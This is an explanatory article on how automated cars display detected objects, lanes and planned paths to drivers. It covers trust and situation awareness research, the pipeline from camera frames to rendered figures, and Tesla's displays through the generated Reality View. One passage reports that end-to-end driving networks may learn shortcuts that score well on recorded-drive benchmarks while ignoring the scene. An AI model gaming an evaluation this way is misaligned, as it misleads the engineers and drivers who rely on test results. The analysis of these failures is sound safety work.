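# Visualizing what driving automation perceives: detected objects, lanes and planned paths

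## What do these displays show, and why would a driver need them?

An environment rendering is a computer-drawn picture of a car's surroundings, based on data from the car's sensors and software. Many cars with driving automation show one, either on the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel or on the larger center screen in the middle of the dashboard. It usually shows the car, nearby vehicles and people, lane lines and the system's planned path. Its viewers include people who must supervise the automation and robotaxi passengers, who don't have to. Researchers disagree about whether the picture helps people supervise better.

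A driver is on a city street, with the system steering and controlling the speed. Forty meters ahead, a cyclist rides close to a row of parked cars. The driver sees the cyclist through the windshield, then glances down to check whether the screen shows the cyclist too. The middle of the screen shows a model of the driver's own car, viewed from behind and above. Simplified figures represent the other road users, here a van and two people on the sidewalk. Lines mark the edges of the lane, and a colored band running forward from the hood shows the planned path, which is the route the system intends the car to follow over the next seconds. A small steering-wheel symbol indicates that the system is on. The cyclist, if displayed, appears as a small figure on a bicycle near the right-hand lane line.

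Cars on sale have all of these elements. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual lists vehicles, pedestrians, curbs and bicycles among the objects shown in the instrument cluster. The steering-wheel icon is gray while the feature is available and turns blue once the feature controls the car. Tesla's support page, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, explains that a blue line represents the driving path. According to Tesla's *Owners Manual* for the Model Y, an expanded view in that car adds stop lights and objects such as trash cans and poles.

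### Perception, prediction and planning

The driver would need some idea of how the software works to know what a missing cyclist means. A classic driving system divides its work into perception, prediction and planning. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) uses these stages as a framework for deciding what to draw. Cameras, radars, laser scanners, maps and satellite positioning supply data for a model of the environment. Perception finds the objects in that model. A detection is the software's report of an object, such as a bicycle at a certain place in a certain camera frame. Prediction estimates what each object will do next, for example, that the cyclist will swing out to get around a parked car. Planning then chooses a maneuver, such as slowing down or moving over.

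The road users and lane lines drawn on the screen come from perception, and the planned path comes from planning. Tesla's display also highlights the objects that the system is, in the manual's words, "actively controlling for", and this highlighting comes from planning too. The engagement symbol belongs to none of the three stages, since it concerns how the work is divided between car and driver.

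The scene above has no separate element for predictions. Colley and colleagues had to invent one for their mock-up, a video of a city drive with graphics laid over the windshield view. A circle above each pedestrian and cyclist was dark blue if the software predicted that the person would cross, light blue if it predicted that the person would stay on the sidewalk, and yellow if it could not predict which. Arrows showed the predicted routes of other vehicles. The mock-up represented a highly automated car, which its occupant does not have to supervise.

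Each stage can fail while the others work, so a display that shows a cyclist correctly doesn't guarantee that the car will respond correctly. The software may have detected the bicycle but wrongly expect it to continue straight. In *How can humans understand their automated cars*, a review of the interfaces then on sale, Carsten and Martens (2018) observe that systems often indicated they had detected the road markings but drove out of the lane anyway.

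An empty space on the screen is ambiguous too. The software may have failed to detect an object there, or it may have detected one that the display leaves out. Tesla's manual warns that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, which includes camera data that may not be shown. Colley and colleagues drew every object relevant to driving because they assumed that people would take an undrawn object for an undetected one. If they are right, drivers will sometimes think the software has missed an object that it detected. Filtering and drawing also make the picture differ from what the software detected. In newer designs, where a single neural network handles most of the processing from camera image to steering, the car's plan may not even depend on the objects drawn.

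### Supervising a car and riding in one

How much these displays matter depends on what the person in the driver's seat has to do. This is usually described using six levels of driving automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced in 2014. At Level 0, the car gives only warnings and momentary help. At Level 1, it supports either steering or speed control, and at Level 2 it supports both. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout on the levels, states that the human is driving at all three of these levels, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a system at Level 3 or above performs the complete driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system works under limited conditions and can ask the human to take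 over. A Level 4 system also has limits but does not require the human to take over, and a Level 5 system has no limits on where it can drive.

In partial automation, or Level 2, the car steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act at any moment. Most of the disputed displays are in Level 2 cars. Tesla tells owners in its manual, "You are driving Model S at all times."

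Carsten and Martens think that a passenger in a driverless car, who can sleep, needs information about the journey, costs, shared rides and emergencies, and not much else. A supervising driver has to know whether the system is on, and should be able to find out with one short glance. The driver also has to know whether the system can handle steering and speed in the present conditions, and whether it can manage an upcoming roundabout. Showing the SAE level on the dashboard would not help, in their view, because the levels are far too coarse to indicate any of this.

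Seeing the cyclist on the screen reassures the passenger. Even if that reassurance is unfounded, it can't lead the passenger to neglect supervising the car, because the passenger has no duty to do so. The driver does have that duty, and must step in largely when the software has got something wrong. Because the same software produces the picture, the picture may also be wrong at those moments.

A driver also cannot rely on a Level 2 system to warn them in time that they need to take over. Carsten and Martens point out that these systems fail fairly unpredictably, so the driver has to monitor them constantly. But they quote Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. They also describe a 2012 driving-simulator experiment by Carsten and others, in which drivers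 were allowed, but not encouraged, to do other things. Those who had already experienced hands-off lane keeping together with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, watched a video for 43 percent of their time on the motorway.

### Trust, awareness and modes

Three ideas from research on automation describe what can go wrong between driver and system. All are older than the displays.

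*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help an individual reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current situation. Suppose the system holds its lane well on a clear motorway but handles cyclists erratically. A driver with calibrated trust lets it steer on the motorway and keeps a foot over the brake behind a cyclist. Over-trust exceeds what the system can do, as when the driver answers a text message behind a cyclist because the last fifty cyclists caused no trouble. Distrust falls short of what the system can do.

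Some over-trust is extreme. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, published by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2019, describes a survey in which 6 percent of respondents thought it would be acceptable to nap while using Autopilot, Tesla's older partial automation, compared with 3 percent for other companies' systems. The institute also described a March 2019 crash in Florida in which a Tesla Model 3 went under a tractor-trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators found that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. These findings are consistent with over-trust, but they cannot establish what the driver believed.

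Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows changes in the system's capability. A driver with poor resolution trusts the car almost as much in roadworks as on an empty motorway. A display could therefore help without changing a driver's average trust, if it made trust drop at the right moments. It could also do harm while raising trust ratings on a questionnaire. That harm is hard to undo because, according to Lee and See, people monitor automation less often once they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing even if occasional faults occur.

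Carsten and Martens think calibrated trust is not enough, because trust in a very unreliable system can be low and perfectly calibrated without being useful to the buyer. They also consider over-trust more dangerous than too little trust, and even entertain the argument that too little trust is good for traffic safety because it keeps the driver alert.

The second idea is situation awareness. Endsley (1995) gave the standard definition in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The driver in the opening scene perceives the cyclist, understands that an opening car door would leave the cyclist no room, and anticipates a swerve into the lane. A driver supervising automation needs this awareness of both the road and the automation, because the driver must also judge whether the car will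 slow down. Chen and colleagues later used the same three parts to model transparency, or how far an interface lets people see what a system perceives, intends and expects. In Endsley's account, attention and working memory limit both kinds of awareness. At 50 km/h, a driver who looks at the screen for one second travels about 14 meters without watching the road.

Mode confusion is a driver's false belief about which functions are active and who is steering or controlling speed. Carsten and Martens give the example of the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class of the time, whose steering-wheel symbol turned from green to gray when the steering function was on but not working properly. If no sound accompanies the change, a driver who is watching the road, as the rules require, will probably notice the problem only when the car begins to drift.

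Such problems also occur outside the laboratory. Endsley (2017), in *Autonomous Driving Systems*, recorded six months of her own driving in a Tesla Model S and reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, susceptibility to distraction and more variable situation awareness. The diary records one expert's experience of a car that Tesla has since changed a great deal, so it can show that these problems happen but not how often.

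### The dispute

Should the driver who glances down for the cyclist have a picture to look at, and should its faults be visible?

One side argues that a picture with visible errors teaches drivers the system's limits. If a cyclist flickers on the screen or never appears, that warns the driver that the system may be unreliable on this stretch of road, and perhaps with cyclists in general. In line with this view, Lee and See advise designers to reveal the automation's intermediate results in a form that people can understand, and to design "for appropriate trust not greater trust". Drivers' own publications make a similar case. Cristovao (2022), in *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, concedes that the picture does not exactly match what the car detects, but says that Tesla keeps the two close so that drivers understand well what the car can detect. In November 2026 Tesla began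 giving early-access users Reality View, which recreates the street in real time and shows where the car is set to turn or park. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, thought the best argument for Reality View was a parking maneuver, during which it gave a much better idea of what was around the car and what the car was about to do.

Others argue that a convincing picture encourages drivers to rely on the system and draws their eyes off the road. Carsten and Martens made this case against the display in the Tesla Model S of their day, which showed the surrounding vehicles in their lanes. They argued that it was interesting to watch and good for building trust, but that it distracted the driver for longer and left the driver to infer what the system had not detected. They thought it better suited to Levels 3 and 4. DaSilva (2026) makes the same complaint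 about the newest version in the title *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*. Tesla concedes part of the point in its *Model Y Owner's Manual* for 2022, which warns that some vehicles may not appear and tells drivers, "Never rely on the touchscreen to determine if a vehicle is present".

Lee and See also review a study in which more realistic images made people trust a target-detection aid more and rely more on its cues. In another, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Degraded images lowered trust. None of this work involved cars, but it suggests that the look of a picture can affect trust whether or not the system behind it has improved.

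Showing every flaw may also be risky. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. Flicker is a small, unpredictable fault. If the software detects a cyclist well enough to drive safely but the figure on the screen jitters, a driver may trust the system less than it deserves.

Both sides worry that drivers will trust the automation too much, but they disagree about how drivers use the display. When the system misses an object, nothing appears on the screen, so a driver can notice the miss only by comparing the screen with the road. The argument for visible errors depends on drivers making that comparison often enough, and learning the right lesson from it, to justify the time they spend looking away from the road. For the opposing argument to hold, the tidy picture must change how people drive, not only how they rate the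 car afterward.

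## How does sensor data become a picture on the screen?

A driver who sees the cyclist flicker on the screen can learn from it only if they know the possible causes, which can arise at any stage between the camera and the screen.

Carmakers have built these pictures in much the same way for nearly ten years, according to TMTPost's *四大工程秘密* ("Four Engineering Secrets"), a Chinese trade article from November 2026. The driving software produces a list of boxes, object types and lane lines, and passes it to the chip that runs the car's screens. A 3D graphics engine, like those used in video games, then assembles a scene from ready-made models instead of showing the camera images. Tesla used the Godot engine, and other companies often use Unity or Unreal Engine.

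### From camera frame to drawn figure

The process starts with camera frames, the still images that make up a video. These frames lack some information about the scene. For example, a van may hide half of a cyclist, and a distant cyclist covers only a few pixels.

A neural network called a detector searches each frame for objects. For each one it finds, it outputs a box, a type such as "bicycle" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish four kinds of error in such output: a missed object, a false detection, a wrong type, and a wrong position, size or orientation. A wrong type also affects the estimate of size, according to *PEM* (2023), a paper on simulating perception errors.

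False detections can have mundane causes. In its release notes for FSD Beta 10.11, which CleanTechnica reprinted in 2022, Tesla reported far fewer false detections of pedestrians and bicycles, "especially around tar seams, skid marks, and raindrops", and therefore fewer unnecessary slowdowns.

The software then discards every detection that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the cyclist scores 0.53, 0.48 and 0.55 in three successive frames, the cyclist appears, vanishes and reappears on a raw display, although the score has hardly changed. Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Albireo*, call this detector flicker and attribute it to partly hidden objects, changes in lighting, motion blur and changes in an object's apparent size. A higher threshold would remove more false detections but also more real ones.

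Unless the designer adds some cue, a detection that scores 0.51 gets the same solid figure as one that scores 0.99, so the viewer can't tell how close each was to the threshold. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that even high-scoring detections can be wrong.

*Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) contains a typical case of flicker. Roadside plants sometimes hide a pedestrian walking along a sidewalk. A network that processed each frame separately lost the pedestrian in frames 7 and 9. When the researchers added a module that linked successive frames, the gaps disappeared.

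Next, the software links detections across frames into tracks. For each object it is already following, the tracker predicts a position in the new frame and looks for a detection nearby. A detection that matches no existing track starts a tentative one, which many trackers do not output until further frames confirm it. This keeps most one-frame false detections off the screen, but it also delays the appearance of a real cyclist who has just come out from behind the van. When two road users pass close to each other, the tracker may swap their tracks, so their figures jump or change type.

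Tracking also smooths the position. Taherin and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines the predicted position with the measured one. For a single coordinate, the update is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1, and the filter makes it smaller when measurements are noisy compared with predictions. If the filter predicts that the cyclist is 20 meters ahead, the detector reports 21 meters and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 20.3 meters. The cyclist's figure on the screen therefore jumps less with each measurement error, but it takes a few frames to catch up if the cyclist really is 21 meters away.

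Some of the smoothing can happen earlier, inside the detector. *DetAny4D* (2025) presents a detector that works on video, and its boxes varied 10 to 30 percent less from frame to frame than those of leading single-frame detectors. Its output would look steadier on the screen even without filtering.

If the detector misses an object that already has a track, the tracker can fill the gap with its own prediction. Taherin and colleagues allow this for at most two frames in a row and give the predicted box the confidence score of the last real detection. On 200 dashcam clips, filling gaps raised their accuracy score from about 0.575 to 0.617, on a scale from 0 to 1. Allowing five or eight frames lowered accuracy because boxes stayed after they had stopped matching anything. They designed the system to save energy, but the same trade-off applies to a display, where a short limit makes a cyclist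 flicker and a long one may show a cyclist who has already turned off.

A long allowance for missed detections can also use up the time a driver has to react. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) analyze a scenario with a stopped car ahead. Their example tracker drops the car after nine misses in a row, and another five are enough to cause a crash. At their assumed rate of ten frames per second, a display that followed this tracker would keep showing the car for most of a second after the last real detection. It would remove the car only about half a second before the last of the five further misses.

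The graphics engine then chooses a stock model for each track. Its library is limited, so a cargo tricycle might appear as a bicycle, a small van or a plain block, or not at all. When the screen shows the wrong vehicle, the driver can't tell whether the detector chose the wrong type or chose correctly but the library had no suitable model. If the software uses the type detected in most of the recent frames, a consistently wrong type will look as steady as a correct one.

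Some things that matter for driving have no type. Tesla's 2022 release notes mention a "general static obstacle network", which predicts the distance to fixed surfaces and helps the car steer near obstacles. A heap of gravel could therefore affect the car's path without matching any model in the library.

Finally, the engine draws the scene and moves the figures smoothly between updates. This step can also introduce errors. According to the same release notes, a faster data connection made the picture more stable, which suggests that earlier stutters did not always mean the car's perception was poor.

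### What smoothing hides

An invented example shows how much filtering can change the display. The software detects a car in 90 percent of frames and a cyclist in 60 percent. An unfiltered display leaves out the car in 10 percent of frames and the cyclist in 40 percent, so the driver can easily see that the software detects the cyclist less reliably.

A second display removes a figure only after five misses in a row and restores it at the next detection. If each frame is independent, the chance that any given five frames are all misses is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, for the car and 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, for the cyclist. At ten frames per second, the car would vanish about once every three hours. The cyclist would vanish about four times a minute, for around a sixth of a second each time. A driver who glances at the screen now and then would almost certainly not notice these gaps, so both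 figures would look solid.

However, errors in different frames are not always independent. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain in *The missing link* that this depends on the cause. Rain may disturb each measurement of an oncoming car separately, but if the car's reflective surface causes the error, the error recurs in frame after frame because the surface doesn't change.

Real perception errors can last many seconds. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compared the output of research perception systems with hand-labeled recordings of real drives. In one case, a system failed for about 16 seconds to report a vehicle in the car's own lane. In another, a tracker followed a nonexistent object ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the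 cases don't show how common such long errors are. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) reports shorter errors, with three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total in 1.4 hours of recordings.

Piazzoni and colleagues model runs of missed detections with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous frame was a miss. If the frame after a miss is also a miss 90 percent of the time, the average run lasts ten frames. The chance that five consecutive frames are all misses is then the overall miss rate times 0.9⁴.

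| | Missing from the raw display | Missing after smoothing, independent frames | Missing after smoothing, clustered misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, detected in 90% of frames | 10% | 0.001% | about 7% |
| Cyclist, detected in 60% of frames | 40% | about 1% | about 26% |

When misses are clustered, the smoothed display no longer hides the difference between the car and the cyclist. It removes the short gaps and the first four frames of each long one. A figure vanishing from a smoothed display is therefore more serious than one vanishing from a raw display, because the software has probably lost the object for some time. The short gaps also tend to be less dangerous. In simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, gap length affected collisions more than the overall detection rate did.

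This weakens the case for raw displays somewhat, since much of what they add is brief flicker. Many of the errors they would show are also harmless. Kaul and colleagues estimated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error, and 65 to 93 percent fell below their thresholds for concern. Still, brief flicker that a smoothed display would hide could help a driver judge whether the system is generally weak at detecting cyclists.

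Both kinds of display show empty road where the software failed to detect an object, and they draw a false detection that lasts 19 seconds as solidly as a real car.

It would help if the software could warn that it was probably missing something. Yatbaz and colleagues tried to build such a monitor for a detector that uses laser-scanner data. In 15 percent of their test frames, the detector had missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 meters ahead of the car. Using low confidence scores to find these frames worked worse than chance. The researchers think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one with a high score. Their best monitor examined activity inside the detector over several frames. When they set it to catch 95 percent of the frames with a miss, it also raised a false alarm in 76 percent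 of the others, which is so often that a driver would soon learn to ignore it.

### Camera views without detections

Many cars can also show a surround view, which looks like a picture taken from above. According to TMTPost, the software flattens the images from wide-angle cameras around the car and pastes them onto the inside of a virtual 3D bowl. The ground looks roughly right because the floor of the bowl lies where the ground is. People and vehicles look stretched because they stand up from the ground, and the bowl's surface doesn't match their real positions. The stretching gets worse as the viewpoint moves away from the real cameras.

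If the cyclist is next to the car, the surround view will normally show the cyclist, whether or not the detector has found anyone. It doesn't depend on a detection threshold or a stock model, so it is more dependable than an environment rendering for seeing what is beside the car. But it doesn't show what the software has recognized, so a driver could see the cyclist clearly on the screen while the car prepared to move into the same space.

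An environment rendering has the opposite weakness, since it shows only what the software has reported. A display can combine the two by marking detections on the real scene, as Colley and colleagues did in their windshield mock-up. The driver could then notice an unmarked cyclist without comparing the screen with the road, but still couldn't be sure that the software had missed the cyclist.

### What the screen shows and what the planner uses

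A supervising driver most needs to know whether the car will take a cyclist into account, meaning whether the planned path would be different if the cyclist weren't there. The driver can't tell for certain from the screen, because the planner may use an object that isn't displayed or ignore one that is.

| | The planner uses it | The planner does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | The cyclist appears, and the car leaves room | The cyclist appears, but has no effect on the path |
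| Not on the screen | The car steers around a heap of gravel that the display has no model for | The software has missed the cyclist completely |

The driver can see which row an object is in, but safety depends on the column.

In a conventional system, the display and the planner use the same list of objects, so they usually match. They can still differ because engineers set them up for different purposes. A planner might reasonably respond to a doubtful detection close ahead, while the display waits for confirmation to avoid flicker. The display might also keep showing an object for a few frames after the planner has dropped the track. Some objects on the list don't matter, such as a car parked in a driveway.

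The link is much weaker in end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into driving actions without needing a list of objects. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used perception networks only during training. One helped the driving network ignore background such as sky and buildings. The other, which worked with detected objects, helped it recognize when different-looking scenes called for similar driving. This second network raised one driving network's score on a demanding benchmark from 46.3 to 47.7. Both perception networks were discarded after training, so the finished driving network produces no boxes that a screen could draw. Other work, such as *GGDriver* (2026), leaves out perception labels even in training.

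To get a picture from such a system, a carmaker has to add a separate output. The camera images first pass through a shared part of the network, often called an encoder, which turns them into an internal description of the scene. One branch then uses this description to drive the car, and another uses it to produce the picture. The driving branch doesn't need any input from the picture branch. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on a research design of this type, ParaDrive, whose planner operates independently of the perception tasks trained alongside it. According to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), studies of ParaDrive found that engineers could remove some perception and prediction modules without making the driving worse. If one of those modules had supplied the screen, removing it would have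 blanked the picture without affecting how well the car drove.

Either branch can therefore fail while the other works. The picture branch may draw the cyclist correctly while the driving branch ignores the cyclist. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) warns of one way this could happen. On some benchmarks that use recorded drives, a planner can score well from the car's own past motion alone, so a network may learn shortcuts that ignore the scene. A recorded drive doesn't change when the planner makes a mistake, so a shortcut that works there might soon fail on the road. A picture from a separate branch would not reveal the shortcut. Conversely, the picture branch may fail to draw an unusual vehicle that the driving branch handles well, and the driver may then intervene unnecessarily.

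The two branches share an encoder. If it has lost all trace of the cyclist, neither branch can recover it from that frame, so a missing figure is still some evidence of trouble. Some end-to-end systems connect perception and planning more closely. Zhang and colleagues mention UniAD, which includes perception, prediction and planning in a single network. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes systems that learn perception and planning together, and calls the perception outputs indispensable for diagnosing failures. That is reasonable for engineers, who can replay a failure, alter the cyclist in the recording and check whether the plan changes. A driver sees the picture once, for a second or so, and can't run that test.

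Tesla's cars now have this kind of design. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, contrasts Tesla's single network with competitors' separate stages for perception, planning and control. TMTPost reports that in the newest version, the encoder's output goes to both a driving model with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a separate model with about 1 billion, which generates the Reality View picture. The driving model therefore receives the same information as the picture model, but it may not use it in the same way. This means the design doesn't support TMTPost's conclusion that the driving model has recognized the puddles and obstacles shown on the screen.

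## What has Tesla shown its drivers?

Tesla's cars have shown drivers a drawing of the road since 2015. The drawing now has much more detail, but it is less closely connected than it was to the software that steers the car.

### From lane lines to the "mind of car"

Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, reached owners in October 2015. The instrument cluster showed the lane lines and a few vehicles, mainly the one directly ahead. By 2018, when Carsten and Martens criticized the display, it showed the surrounding traffic in its lanes. At the end of 2019 Tesla added stop lights, stop signs and some road markings. US owners got a function that braked for red lights several months later. Until then, the car could display a red light correctly but would not brake for it.

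In October 2020 Tesla began testing FSD Beta, its software for city streets, with a small group of customers. The release notes warned that the car might do the wrong thing at the worst time. 新智元's *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026), a Chinese article about the newest display, describes the screen of six years earlier as dots, lines and stick figures. In July 2021 FSD Beta 9 added a more detailed picture, known as the "mind of car" view. A driver who took that name literally would expect the screen to show everything the software used.

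The name was partly justified in 2021, when the figures on the screen came from the same network as the planner's inputs. According to TMTPost, Tesla's software at that stage combined the camera views in a three-dimensional grid to work out which space was occupied. Separate parts of the network then detected lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians, and passed the results to the planner.

Version 10.69.2, from September 2022, marked obstacles that the software had noticed but could not identify, including objects with no suitable model, like the heap of gravel. Drivers could then see whether the software had detected the gravel, because no marker appeared if it had missed it. Tesla made a similar choice for parking. Nedelea recalls that an earlier display drew only the outlines of nearby objects.

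The connection between the screen and the planner weakened with version 12, Tesla's first end-to-end version, which most FSD customers received in 2024. TMTPost reports that Tesla then gradually removed the hand-designed intermediate results from the driving software. The screen kept showing stock models until version 15, so some part of the software must still have produced objects for it, while the driving network depended on them less and less. A driver in 2021 probably learned more about the planner's inputs from the display than a driver in 2025 did.

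### The developer overlay

A hacker known as greentheonly, who studies the software in Tesla's cars, found a developer overlay that owners cannot normally open. It shows Tesla's engineers the software's output on top of the camera images, with boxes around objects and lines along the lanes.

The overlay makes it easy to spot a cyclist the system has not marked, as did the windshield mock-up that Colley and colleagues tested. A misplaced box or wrong object type also stands out because the real object appears right beside it.

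An overlay that helps engineers may not be useful to owners. An engineer can pause a recording and study a single frame, but a driver would have to read a crowded image in a moving car, and would find many unmarked objects that make no difference to the drive. The overlay also requires boxes, which an end-to-end network produces only if engineers add a separate output.

### What Tesla tells owners about the gaps

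Tesla's manuals warn that when the display doesn't show a cyclist, the software may have missed the cyclist or may have allowed for the cyclist without drawing one. The warnings don't help the driver tell which has happened or indicate how often each occurs.

Tesla's release notes have mostly described improvements. In 2022 Tesla reported fewer false detections and a steadier picture. Its notes for version 15, as paraphrased in IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), describe a view of the surrounding road that the car's computer generates in real time, as if seen from above the car. The older cautions apply even more to this view, because drivers will find it much harder to notice something missing from a realistic street than from a gray diagram.

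### Reality View

Tesla began distributing FSD version 15, with Reality View, around November 22, 2026. The center screen now shows what looks like film of the street, taken from behind and above the car. *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game* (Anderson, 2026) describes a scene that includes buildings, trees and street signs as well as vehicles and pedestrians. 新智元 mentions brick buildings, crosswalks, tree shadows and oncoming headlights on a San Francisco street at night.

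The view also shows some of the car's planned movements. A blue arrow over a junction marks the lane the car is about to turn into, and Nedelea notes that it now indicates which exit the car will take from a roundabout. Near the destination, pins mark free parking spaces. When the car reverses, the virtual camera swings around to the front and faces back toward the car, then returns to its position behind once the car moves forward. Drivers can fill the screen with the scene, split it between the scene and the map, or show only the map.

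Reports differ on whether the driver can redirect the car by tapping the picture. 新智元 reports that tapping another pin sends the car to that space at once, and IT之家 also mentions tapping a place in the scene to send the car there. Nedelea describes a test drive of about 25 minutes in which Sawyer Merritt, who makes videos about Tesla, tapped a different space and nothing happened. He had to take over, select the space and switch the system back on before the car parked where he wanted.

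Few owners have the feature so far. Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD v15 startet*, reported that the first release, version 15.0.1, had reached some customers besides Tesla's early-access testers, apparently only those in the United States and Canada with a recent Model Y. Two days later, deCourville (2026), in *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car*, reported that only early-access members could get it. Both say the car needs Tesla's fourth-generation computer, known as Hardware 4 or AI4. Older Hardware 3 cars will not receive version 15. deCourville expected a wider release in December, but it had apparently not begun by December 5.

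### How the picture is made

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on X that Reality View is AI video generated in real time, without a game engine. This makes it a generated video view, a realistic picture that a neural network produces from the car's sensor data. Many viewers of the first videos had assumed that Tesla was running Unreal Engine in its cars, and others had guessed that it was stitching camera images together. Most of what is known about how Reality View works comes from posts by Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, which TMTPost has pieced together.

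First, the shared encoder receives video from the car's cameras and data on the car's motion. Eighteen times a second, it outputs a new set of features, which are long lists of numbers that describe the scene. They can represent depth, the outlines of objects, movement, and the likely path of a pedestrian briefly hidden by a vehicle. The features don't have to include a box around an object or a label such as "bicycle".

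The driving model and the picture generator each receive a copy of the features. *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026) also gives the generator about one billion parameters, citing Musk. The size of the driving model is less certain. TMTPost gives 3 billion parameters, while IT之家 cites an earlier statement by Elluswamy that the version 15 network would grow from about 1 billion to about 10 billion. The two figures may cover different parts.

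The generator is a smaller copy of a "world model" that Tesla runs in its data centers. A world model is a network that has learned from video how scenes look and change, and can produce new video. Elluswamy described Tesla's work on one at a computer vision conference in October 2025. Given a driving action, the data-center version can produce matching video for all eight of a car's cameras. Tesla uses it to show rare dangerous events from new angles and to test the driving software in simulated traffic. Musk called the data-center model nearly pixel-perfect, but that may not be true of the smaller copy, which engineers had to shrink considerably to fit into a car.

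The change of purpose also matters, because a realistic simulated street can be useful for training even if no such street exists, while a supervising driver needs a picture of the street outside.

### From the last picture to the next

Generators of this kind usually start with random noise and gradually remove it until a picture is left, which can take a hundred steps or more and would be far too slow here. Musk named a "conditional mean-flow model" as the solution. TMTPost explains that it follows MeanFlow, a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT published in May 2025. An ordinary generator recalculates the best direction at each small step. A mean-flow network learns the average direction over the whole path from noise to picture, so it can produce the picture in one step or a few.

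In the standard form of the method, t measures how noisy the starting picture is, from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. If u is the average direction that the network predicts, a single step gives:

clean picture = noisy picture − t × u

"Conditional" means that the network also receives the encoder's features when it predicts u. Without them, it would produce a believable street, but that street would match the one outside only by chance.

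Tesla's generator starts each picture from the previous one instead of from pure noise. It adds some noise to the previous picture, then removes the noise using the latest features as a guide. This makes the task easier, because most of the street looks much the same as it did a moment ago. It also prevents flicker, because details such as bricks or leaves would come out differently each time if every picture started from fresh noise.

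The amount of noise works much like K in the Kalman filter. A little noise preserves much of the old picture, which keeps the video steady, but a cyclist may stay in the picture after turning off the road. Adding a lot lets the generator respond more freely to the new features, though details may change from one picture to the next. The generated view is therefore smoothed too, although no tracker determines when to remove a figure.

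The generator runs once for every four refreshes of the features and produces a block of eight frames, which the screen plays at 36 frames per second. Four refreshes at 18 per second take 222 milliseconds, as does playing eight frames, so the next block is due exactly when the last one ends. Because the screen shows two frames for each set of features, the generator has to produce some of the movement between one set and the next.

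All this uses little of the car's computing power. AI4 has two main chips with three neural-network accelerators each, and according to Musk the generator uses half of one accelerator, or a twelfth of the total. Elluswamy said Reality View needs less computing power than the old 3D graphics did, partly because the encoder already does the demanding work of processing the camera images for the driving model. But Musk said half an accelerator was all that remained on that chip, so the quality of the picture depends partly on how much computing power the rest of the software leaves free.

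### How far behind the road is it?

At 65 mph, a car travels about 6.5 meters during one 222-millisecond block. That distance is a reasonable first estimate of how far the display can lag behind the car's actual position, but a new object may take longer to appear.

If a cyclist comes out from behind a van just after the generator has started on a block, that block won't include the cyclist. The next block, which the generator starts 222 milliseconds later, can. If each block takes the full 222 milliseconds to generate, as TMTPost assumes, the cyclist first appears about 444 milliseconds after coming into view. The cameras, the encoder and the screen add more delay.

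| Speed of the car | Distance in one block (222 ms) | Distance before a new object appears (up to 444 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h, parking | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| 50 km/h, city street | 3.1 m | 6.2 m |
| 65 mph, highway | 6.5 m | 12.9 m |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and the true delay could be shorter if the generator finishes early. The generator could also have learned to draw moving objects slightly ahead of their last known positions, which would make the picture look more up to date, but the driver would be seeing a prediction. The delay matters most for stationary or crossing objects. A car ahead traveling at the Tesla's speed stays at the same distance, so a late picture of it is still nearly right.

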